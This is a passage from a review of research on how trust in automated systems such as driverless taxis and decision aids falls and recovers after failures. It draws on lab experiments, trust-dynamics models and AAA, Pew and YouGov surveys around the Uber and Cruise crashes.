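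Research on cars has produced a similar result. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites 2020 studies by Gill and by Awad and colleagues in which people considered harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an automated car caused it than when an ordinary driver did. It also cites work by Bigman and colleagues, who found less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

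People can blame a machine less than a person for the same failure and still lose more trust in it, because moral judgment and trust are separate. Suppose a driver runs a red light while reading a text message and injures a cyclist, and a driverless taxi does the same because of a software fault. Someone might think that the driver deserves prison and that punishing the taxi would be absurd. The same person might want every taxi with that software taken off the road immediately, but see no reason to stop other people from driving. In some experiments, people who saw an adviser make a mistake reduced their reliance on it more when it was an algorithm than when it was a human, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

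### Spillover from one algorithm to another

One item in the questionnaire on the nuclear plant tested for spillover by describing an accident at a plant in another state. It lowered trust in the fictitious plant's management, though by less than most of the other bad news did. People generalize from human errors too. In an experiment Eiser and White describe, a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, and participants lost a good deal of trust in that doctor and a smaller amount in doctors generally.

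Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalize more from a machine's failure than from a person's. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total, people typically read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person working for a government. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a *different* algorithm or person doing similar work elsewhere was to fail too. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits how freely they could choose whichever analysis looked best afterward.

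One experiment used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 by the state's algorithm, without explanation. Half of the 205 participants read this true version, and the others read that a person had made the decision. Each group then rated how likely the same kind of decision-maker, algorithm or person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

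The gap, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), was 0.36. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in computing or high technology (0.34). The largest gap in the main experiments was 0.65. Spillover of this kind shifts people's expectations consistently but moderately.

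The proposed explanation is that people think algorithms are much alike. In an experiment, 502 participants rated the algorithms doing such work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than the people doing it (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI made no measurable difference. People who felt uncomfortable with new technology generalized more.

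If that explanation is correct, telling people that algorithms differ should shrink the effect, and it did. Some participants read that different states used different contractors, and that their algorithms had very little in common. Their average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, against 5.28 among those who didn't read this. The rating for a second person was 4.45, so most of the gap between algorithm and person had gone, though the sample was too small to rule out a remaining difference of about half a point. The note was also unusually blunt. A driverless taxi company could truthfully say after a rival's crash that its own software is different, but the public could reasonably wonder whether both companies had overlooked the same danger.

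Human oversight had an even larger effect. Participants rated the chance of an error at 4.30 when they read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 for the algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. This could help explain a milder public reaction to driver assistance than to driverless taxis, although Autopilot's record suggests that the reassurance people take from human oversight might be misplaced.

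The experiments lack an important comparison group, one that read about an algorithm without reading about a failure. Participants may have expected more mistakes from a second algorithm simply because they expected more mistakes from algorithms in general. The experiment with different contractors counts against this, because a general suspicion of algorithms should have persisted after participants read the note, and it mostly didn't. But the results on willingness to use a service are more open to doubt. Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would apply for benefits they needed if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to calculate them. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing, with a *d* of 0.27 for disability benefits and 0.55 for aid to families with children.

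The expectation that the second algorithm would fail accounted for only about a quarter to a third of that difference. A dislike of dealing with algorithms is an obvious candidate for the rest. Spillover probably does make people a little less willing to use other systems, but attributing the whole difference to the failure in the news would overstate its effect.

People may also generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's or a brand's. In a further experiment with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same scandal to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). How a news report describes a crash could therefore affect how far the damage spreads. "A self-driving car hit a pedestrian" may make readers doubt all self-driving cars, while "Cruise hit a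 pedestrian" may limit more of the doubt to Cruise. Nobody in these experiments read about a crash, however, so extending the result from benefit calculations to road deaths is a guess.

### Readers are not passengers

The readers who rated an imaginary algorithm's chance of failing on a seven-point scale lost nothing if they were wrong. Lee and See define trust as involving vulnerability, and these readers weren't vulnerable. Slovic's respondents were predicting how their trust would change, which people may do badly. The surveys around Chernobyl suggest that attitudes can stay fairly steady even after a catastrophe.

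The experiments are weakest on whether trust recovers, because nearly all of them took one set of ratings, minutes after participants read a single story. Unlike these readers, regular passengers go on to take more trips in which nothing goes wrong, and those trips might restore trust faster than the questionnaires suggest. But passengers who are so frightened by a crash that they stop riding will never have the good experiences that could change their minds.

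In some settings, people have hardly any choice for researchers to observe. Tammy Dobbs couldn't ask Arkansas for a human assessor instead of the algorithm. As Longoni and colleagues note, people who need a public service can usually decide only whether to apply for it. Someone who depends on daily care may still apply even if they have very little trust in the system.

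## Laboratory experiments on trust and use after a system fails

People who use an automated system see its successes as well as its failures, while newspaper readers hear mostly about the failures. Researchers can recreate the user's experience in a laboratory by having people work with a system that usually performs well but fails at chosen moments. They can measure how far trust falls, whether it recovers, and whether people also use the system less.

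### Simulated control rooms

In an influential 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each one manually or leave it on automatic. As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

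Lee and Moray then built a time-series model, which predicts trust after each trial from trust after the previous trial, the plant's performance and whether a fault occurred. In simplified form,

T(t) = a × T(t − 1) + b × P(t) − c × F(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, and F is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the model to people's ratings. In this version, c sets the size of the drop after a fault and a sets how long the drop lasts. If a were 0.8, for example, a third of the drop would remain after five trouble-free trials and about a tenth after ten. A fault could therefore reduce trust a great deal, but only for a short time.

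*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains changes in trust with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, so people put less effort into checking it, and if nothing goes wrong they check even less. A failure triggers the negative loop, which lowers trust and makes people more careful. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

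They tested this on 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair once the student approved. Before approving, students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, compares two groups that each received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. One group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

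Among students with no early failure, trust rose for the first hour and a half. The wrong diagnosis at the end then erased all the trust gained over 20 correct ones, leaving it slightly below its starting level. This is among the laboratory results closest to the popular version of the asymmetry claim. In the other group, the early error lowered trust sharply, and the loss was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the first group's level.

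### The size of each gain and loss

The control-room experiments included only one or two failures per person. Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment included many more, so it can be used to estimate how much a typical success or failure changes trust. Each of the 75 participants first studied 150 pictures. Then, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and gave a final answer. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final answer was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

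| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

If each row counts equally, a wrong recommendation cost 4.3 points on average and a right one gained about 1.6. A failure therefore moved trust 2.7 times as far as a success. But successes were more common. If r is the proportion of recommendations that are right, trust stays level when

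r × 1.57 = (1 − r) × 4.3

which gives r ≈ 0.73. An aid that is right more than about 73% of the time should gain trust overall, even though each failure costs more than each success earns. The exact threshold is uncertain because some rows were more common than others. Combining the smallest loss with the largest gain puts it at 66%, and the largest loss with the smallest gain puts it at 81%.

On average, a failure lowered trust 2.7 times as much as a success raised it. This is far below the nine to one ratio that would have kept trust from rising in the most reliable aid, which was right nine times for every failure. Consistent with this, average trust after 40 trials was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

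Participants also judged the aid partly by results it didn't fully control. When they had started with the right answer and the aid contradicted it, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Similarly, when a car nearly causes a crash, drivers who grab the wheel in time might lose less trust in it than those who don't, even though the car has the same defect.

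However, average gains and losses can't predict how trust changes over long use. If every success added 1.6 points, trust in a good aid would eventually pass 100, the top of the scale. Fixed gains and losses also predict a gap of about 23 points between the 80% and 90% groups by the end, but the actual gap was 8. The gains probably shrink as trust approaches 100.

### A model in which trust settles down

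Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the steps do shrink. It represents a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution with two parameters, α and β. In this model α works as a running total of good experience and β as a running total of bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

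trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. Suppose α is 9, β is 1 and both weights are 1, so trust starts at 0.90. A success raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82. Even with equal weights, the failure moves trust nine times as far as the success, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise.

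If a system succeeds with probability r, trust in the long run approaches

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

When the weights are equal, this is r, so long-run trust matches the system's reliability. Giving failures more weight lowers trust below reliability, but by less when failures are rarer. In Guo and Yang's example, a failure has a weight of 50 and a success has a weight of 20. Long-run trust would then be 0.78 for a system that works 90% of the time and 0.98 for one that works 99% of the time.

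The model gives every failure the same weight, but a severe failure could have a much larger one. Suppose α and β both start at 1, a success has a weight of 1 and a severe failure has a weight of 100. If the failure comes after 10 successes, trust drops from 0.92 to 0.10, and it takes 1,100 further successes to restore it. If the failure comes after 1,000 successes, trust drops only from 0.999 to 0.91. Similarly, in the Poisson calculations for driverless fleets, a death counted for less the farther the fleet had driven. A person's trust may not depend on such a long history, and a one-hour session is too short to test whether it does.

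Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who received automated warnings of threats while controlling simulated drones. Its predictions of trust were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, a smaller error than that of earlier models. Guo and Yang also identified three types of participants: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicted; "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low; and "oscillators", whose trust swung widely.

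Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types in a larger experiment, with 130 people doing a similar task. The threat detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Participants could check the drone images themselves before deciding, but this took time away from a second task, keeping a moving circle on target.

| Type | Number of people | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure | Trials in which they followed the detector without checking |
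|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

Averaged across all 130 people, a failure had about 1.5 times the weight of a success, but most people gave successes slightly more weight. At the start, a failure still moved these people's trust about 1.5 times as far as a success did, because their trust began above the middle of the scale. The disbelievers, about a fifth of the sample, gave a failure 15 times the weight of a success. For a detector that is right 70% of the time, the model's formula gives long-run trust of about 0.73 for the majority, close to the detector's actual reliability, and about 0.13 for the disbelievers.

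An average fall in trust may therefore hide a moderate, fairly sensible reaction by most users and a severe one by a minority. The disbelievers had expected less of automated systems before the experiment began, so their reaction didn't come only from the failures they saw. They checked the images far more often than the majority did, but the three groups' scores for detecting threats did not differ significantly. Because this checking led them to neglect the other task, the disbelievers averaged 963 points out of 1,500 overall, compared with 1,082 for the majority.

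Predicting who will react this way is harder. Chung and Yang predicted participants' categories from their personality and attitudes with 70% accuracy, but 70% of participants were Bayesian decision makers, so putting everyone in that category would have been about as accurate.

### Severe errors, early errors and late errors

Unlike these experiments, *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compared a serious failure with a trivial one. Its 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful pictures. An AI system classified 14 images for them. It made no mistakes for some participants and one for the others, flagging something harmless as dangerous on the first image, the last, or a random one in between. A separate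 group of 117 people had already judged which mistakes were severe.

People who saw a severe mistake on the last image had the lowest average trust, at 2.72 out of 5. Average trust was 3.35 among those who saw a mild mistake on the last image. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues found significant differences between particular conditions only in the military setting. There, a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake. In the social media setting, the equivalent gap was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. With only about 23 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so the result is poor evidence that social media users forgive severe mistakes.

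It is also uncertain whether a mistake's severity matters more when the mistake comes late. Once Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistakes, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but their interaction was not significant (p = 0.08). Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, so those who saw the mistake first watched 13 correct classifications before giving their rating, while those who saw it last gave theirs right afterward. The effect of timing may arise because people give recent events more weight, or because those who saw the mistake last had no chance to regain their trust.

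Rossi and colleagues, whose work Freel and colleagues cite, found the opposite effect of timing with a companion robot. Severe errors at the beginning of the interaction reduced trust more than severe errors at the end. In both experiments, severe errors reduced trust more than mild ones, so severity is a better guide than timing to how people will react.

The effect of a failure may also depend on the failures before it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper on nothing. Participants considered freezing the least severe failure. Trust depended strongly on the severity of the latest failure and less on the severity of the one before. Tabatabaei and colleagues concluded that a severe failure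 is especially damaging after a mild one, because the mild failure leads people to expect later failures to be mild too.

Their analysis supports a weaker conclusion. A failure lowered trust more when the previous failure had been mild, but the test of whether this was especially true of severe failures was not significant (p = 0.19). The test also had little chance of detecting such a difference, because only six participants experienced two freezes in a row, the only sequence in which one mild failure followed another.

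### Recovery within a single drive

Drivers in two German simulator experiments regained their trust faster than the students in the spacecraft simulation. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove them along a simulated highway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, alerted the driver, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. On a seven-point scale, this group's average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the car next overtook successfully. After the last time it did so, their trust averaged 6.0, compared with 5.7 among people whose car did not malfunction on this drive.

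Drivers in both groups had already experienced a similar malfunction in practice before the one midway through the drive. In the second experiment, with 47 people, some drivers had no such practice, and their trust also fell and recovered within the drive. Drivers who had learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction, and had experienced one in practice, showed no significant drop in trust.

The averages show no lasting loss, but the groups were small enough that a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The results may differ from those of the spacecraft simulation because the systems failed in different ways. The spacecraft aid gave a wrong diagnosis without warning, so students had to discover the error themselves and then wonder which other diagnoses might be wrong. The car warned its drivers of the problem and stopped safely, so they saw a backup system work as well as a fault.

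Everyone in the simulators also had to continue the drive, so laboratory recovery times apply mainly to people who keep using a system, such as commuters with no convenient alternative, and are of little use for understanding those who stop.

### The first failure

The first failure tends to reduce trust the most. In the puzzle experiment, average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the robot's first failure, and the second and third failures did not change it significantly. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Nesset and colleagues. In the spacecraft simulation, too, the second wrong diagnosis lowered trust less than the first.

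A first failure has more effect than later ones partly because it corrects a bigger misunderstanding of the system. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators sometimes rely too heavily on automation that has worked well for a long time before it first fails. Operators who have never seen the system make an error may not think to check for one.

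Reichenbach and colleagues measured this danger by counting the students who approved the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20%) approved the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The early failure reduced students' trust in the aid somewhat and probably made the spacecraft safer.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless. Six of 22 approved the wrong diagnosis when it followed five correct ones, and three of 22 approved it when it followed 20. The numbers are too small to show that longer experience helped, but they do not support the idea that complacency grows with every success.

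After a first failure, people may become more careful only about the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people work with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms during training later monitored the alarms more carefully, but were no more careful about checking the diagnoses. Their trust was specific in Lee and See's sense, because it differed between the aid's functions. Such specific trust is reasonable if the two functions are independent, but dangerous if the same defect affects both. A driver who has seen a car miss a stop sign might watch every intersection closely and still assume that the car will detect a pedestrian.

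### Whether people stop using the system

Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between operators' trust in automation and how much they used it. Operators preferred to do the task by hand when they distrusted the automation, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more.

Operators weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in their own skill. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis based on four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, examined how both related to operators' choice between automatic and manual control. Summarizing other work on this question, Yang and colleagues write that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take over when the reverse is true.

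Whether operators keep using an automatic system after a failure therefore depends on whether their trust in it still exceeds their confidence in manual control, not just on how far trust has fallen. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump at 8 out of 10, and a fault lowers it to 6. An operator whose confidence in running the pump by hand is 4 would leave it on automatic, but one whose confidence is 7 would switch to manual. A survey that measured only trust would not reveal this difference. By this reasoning, a failure should reduce use most where people have a good alternative, as many car owners do because they can drive themselves.

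How thoroughly people check an aid's diagnoses is another measure of reliance. In the spacecraft simulation, checking changed less than trust did. Students who had seen the aid fail at the start looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% among those who hadn't. That gap lasted the whole two hours, even as trust partly recovered. Both groups kept using the aid and took about the same time to decide.

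People who check a system carefully haven't always stopped relying on it. Eleven students in the spacecraft experiment approved the wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of them had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five were barely aware, or not aware at all, of what the readings showed. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. These people would look vigilant in a log of mouse clicks. Similarly, a driver with both eyes on the road may not be ready to correct a driver assistance system's mistake.

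People can also keep using an automated system after a much worse failure. Freel and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants still relied on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. They may have judged that the monitor was still useful, or been too busy to manage without it.

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasting. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including imperfect ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Unlike giving a lower rating, choosing the worse forecaster cost participants money.

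Later attempts to reproduce algorithm aversion have had mixed results, and in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants adjusted their own estimates more when they believed that advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The two findings are partly compatible, because these participants generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes beforehand. People may start out favoring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it err. But the Bayesian decision makers in the drone experiments saw their detector fail dozens of times and still followed it without checking in 42% of trials, so seeing a machine make mistakes is not enough by itself to make people give it up.

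### Students, small stakes and harmless failures

Participants in these experiments had little to lose, like the people who answered questionnaires about nuclear plants. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a wrong answer could cost a participant part of a bonus worth $1 to $5. The engineering students received 70 euros and were in no danger if their simulated spacecraft lost oxygen. Tabatabaei and colleagues had to make every robot failure safe for ethical reasons. The military operators in Freel and colleagues' study came closest to a severe failure, but they only had to imagine its consequences.

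The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may tolerate a laboratory error that would frighten them in a moving car, or they may abandon a laboratory aid more readily than a real one because they lose almost nothing by doing without it. Most participants were in their twenties, except in Freel and colleagues' online sample, and few laboratory sessions lasted more than a few hours. None of these experiments reproduced the experience of someone who has ridden in driverless taxis every week for two years.

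The largest difference is how often the systems failed. Yang and colleagues' participants saw between 4 and 12 failures in 40 trials. Even the spacecraft aid, which was among the most reliable, was wrong at least once in 21 diagnoses. These participants learned what an ordinary failure looked like and could revise their opinion after each one. Most driverless taxi passengers will never experience a severe failure, and those who do will probably experience only one. Researchers could in principle use the Beta model to predict how these passengers' trust would change, but they would need to know how many uneventful rides it takes to outweigh a serious injury. They cannot learn that from experiments with harmless failures.

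## Opinion surveys before and after well-publicised crashes

Pollsters were already asking Americans about driverless cars when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and they kept asking through later crashes. Their surveys therefore cover real severe failures, which researchers cannot ethically cause in an experiment.

AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed drivers about self-driving vehicles every year since 2016, according to CarPro. Drivers say whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle to carry them, would be afraid to ride in it, or are unsure. A dash in the table means that press reports gave only the share who were afraid. The 60% for 2020 was calculated by subtracting the shares for the other two answers from 100%.

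| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2020 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| 2021 | 54% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| January 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| January 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

### The Uber death

Drivers were becoming less afraid of self-driving cars before one operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% were afraid in early 2017, and by December the figure was 63%. AAA ran an extra survey a few weeks after the crash, and *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 73% were afraid.

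With about 1,000 respondents, sampling error would not usually produce a ten-point rise in four months. Other automated-car incidents were also in the news, but the timing makes Herzberg's death the most likely main cause.

The share of drivers who said they were afraid rose from 63% in December to 73% after the crash. That is equivalent to about a quarter of the remaining drivers changing their minds. Fear was still below its early 2017 level of 78%. The crash undid two-thirds of an improvement that had taken less than a year, which fits badly with the idea that trust is slow to build.

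Trust followed a similar path. Fortune (2018) reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier. Most of that gain had gone by April, but 20% would still trust one, compared with 19% in early 2017 (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017).

Korosec reports the sharpest change among millennials, with the share who were afraid rising from 49% to 64%. AAA called them the most rattled generation, but their fear may have risen more simply because more of them had been unafraid to begin with. Their 15-point rise is equivalent to 29% of unafraid millennials changing their minds, compared with 27% of unafraid drivers overall.

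In the next survey, published in March 2019, 71% were still afraid. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that AAA attributed this to the incidents of 2018. The loss of trust therefore seems to have lasted most of a year, far longer than in the German simulator experiments. Hardly any respondents could have ridden in a driverless car by then, so almost none had uneventful trips of their own to weigh against the news.

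### The change of method after 2019

By 2021 only 54% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, according to Carscoops' *Study Shows Two-Thirds Of U.S. Drivers Are Scared Of Self-Driving Cars*. The lower figure may reflect a change in AAA's survey method as well as fading memories of the Uber crash. AAA conducted its 2019 survey by telephone, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* noted. Its recent surveys have reached most people online, and CarPro dates a change in methodology to 2021.

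The change probably explains why so many more people answered "unsure". Their share was 7% in April 2018, 28% in 2020, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, and 30% in 2022, according to Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says*. People are likely to choose "unsure" more readily when they see it on a screen than when they have to volunteer it to an interviewer. Since the increase had begun by 2020, AAA may have altered the question before it changed the rest of the survey.

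Whether opinion recovered depends on the measure. Fewer drivers were afraid in 2022 than just after Herzberg's death (55%, down from 73%), but fewer would have trusted the car, too (15%, down from 20%). A survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body that AAA founded, gives further reason to doubt a recovery. *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020, whereas fear fell by 13 points in AAA's own series over roughly the same period.

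Other pollsters' results are also hard to compare over time. Pew Research Center, for example, changed the wording of its questions on driverless cars and warned readers not to compare its 2017 figures directly with later ones.

### The 2023 jump and the Cruise crash

The largest rise in AAA's series came in January 2023, when the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68%. The share who would trust the cars fell from 15% to 9%, according to AAA (2023). The Cruise crash can't explain these changes, because it happened more than eight months after the survey. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that AAA questioned the 949 drivers from January 13 to 17.

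AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, said that AAA had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust, and pointed to well-known crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on existing technology. Autoblog (2024) suggested that the cause was a pileup in San Francisco at Thanksgiving 2022, which a Tesla driver blamed on the car's "Full Self-Driving" software. If either explanation is right, failures of driver assistance spilled over into fear of driverless cars.

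Spillover of this kind is plausible because many people confuse the two technologies. In the 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. In 2024, only 43% of consumers could correctly identify full automation, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). But Brannon and Autoblog both offered their explanations after seeing the result, and fear stayed almost level between 2021 and 2022 despite earlier fatal Autopilot crashes.

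AAA's January 2024 survey suggests that one severe crash does not reliably make the public more afraid of self-driving cars. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that 66% of the 1,010 drivers surveyed were afraid, two points fewer than a year before, even though Cruise's car had injured the pedestrian about 14 weeks earlier. The margins of error of the two surveys combine to about six points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of eight points to a rise of four. That range excludes a rise as large as the one in 2018.

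Fear was already high, which left less room for it to grow. But 32% of drivers were not afraid in January 2023, and if a quarter of them had changed their minds, as in 2018, about 76% of drivers would have been afraid. Perhaps it matters more that the victim of the Cruise crash survived and that Cruise's taxis ran in only a few cities.

The crash could still have had an effect that the survey missed. Whatever caused the jump in 2023 may have been wearing off, in which case fear might have fallen further without the crash. AAA can't rule this out because it has no control group of similar drivers who never heard about Cruise. A stronger study would question the same people before and after a crash, and compare the city where it happened with one that has no driverless taxis. Eiser and his colleagues questioned the same people before and after the Chernobyl disaster, without a comparison group,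 and found only a modest shift in attitudes.

By January 2025 the share of respondents who reported fear had fallen to 61%, according to InsideEVs. The seven-point fall over two years is slightly more than sampling error would explain, and the Cruise crash happened in the middle of that period.

In 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024, AAA blamed recent incidents for people's fears, whether or not fear had risen since the previous survey. There are always recent incidents, so they can't by themselves explain why fear rises in some years and falls in others. The fatal Uber crash is the only crash in the series with surveys soon before and soon after it and a clear rise in fear between them.

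Results from a consistent survey run each summer suggest slower changes in opinion. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) analyzes answers from drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation. Comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways grew. Trust in Level 2 systems also rose in years when NHTSA was investigating fatal crashes involving Autopilot, whereas it should have fallen if deaths drove opinion.

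### Distrust and use of driverless taxis

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% still described themselves as "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

Riding may have reassured people, but those who were already comfortable were also more likely to take a ride. A survey of parents reported by InsideEVs leaves a similar doubt. About 30% of those living where Waymo operates said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere. Residents of the cities Waymo chose may have been more open to the technology before it arrived.

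Surveys disagree on how many people have ridden in a self-driving car. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) put the figure at 4%, based on a May survey of 1,112 people from an opt-in panel. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, found 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults, and James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports 10% from an October 2025 Gallup poll. Growth in ridership can't explain the differences, since the highest figure is the oldest. Some respondents may be counting a trip in a Tesla that was steering itself under a driver's supervision.

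How hostile the public seems also depends on the question. Pew found 71% uncomfortable, but only 55% of YouGov's respondents would not want to ride. The Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 56% were unlikely to try a driverless taxi, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 53% would not choose one in AAA's January 2025 survey. Some people would evidently ride despite being uncomfortable, so surveys about fear or comfort poorly predict how many customers a company would lose after a crash.

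People can also choose driverless taxis for reasons that have little to do with crashes. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County. Of these, 5% had used a driverless taxi service in the past year and 28% had used a service with drivers, such as Uber. Only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from accidents, but 21% of women considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers. A woman going home alone at night might therefore reasonably choose a driverless taxi even if she thinks it more likely to crash.

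Opinion of a company can worsen while more people consider using it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while consideration, the share who would think of using it, grew faster. The two changes may come largely from different people. Someone in a newly served city might start to consider Waymo for trips to the airport, while someone who lives far from the service reads about a crash and thinks less of the company. InsideEVs put Waymo at nearly half a million paid rides a week, though such totals depend on fleet size as well as demand.

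Enthusiasm for driverless cars in general may even have risen. In September 2025, 25% of respondents to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* survey were very or somewhat enthusiastic about their development. By May 2026 the share was 32%, a rise slightly larger than the two surveys' margins of error would explain.

Public beliefs about safety have hardly followed the evidence. In May 2026, 65% of YouGov's respondents thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the opposite. Yet the IIHS had found far fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. James reports that the share of Americans who considered driverless vehicles the safest option on the road fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2025. The technology improved greatly over those years, so the public's trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that it doesn't track changes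 in capability well. Because the distrust has lasted so long, it is hard to attribute to any one crash.

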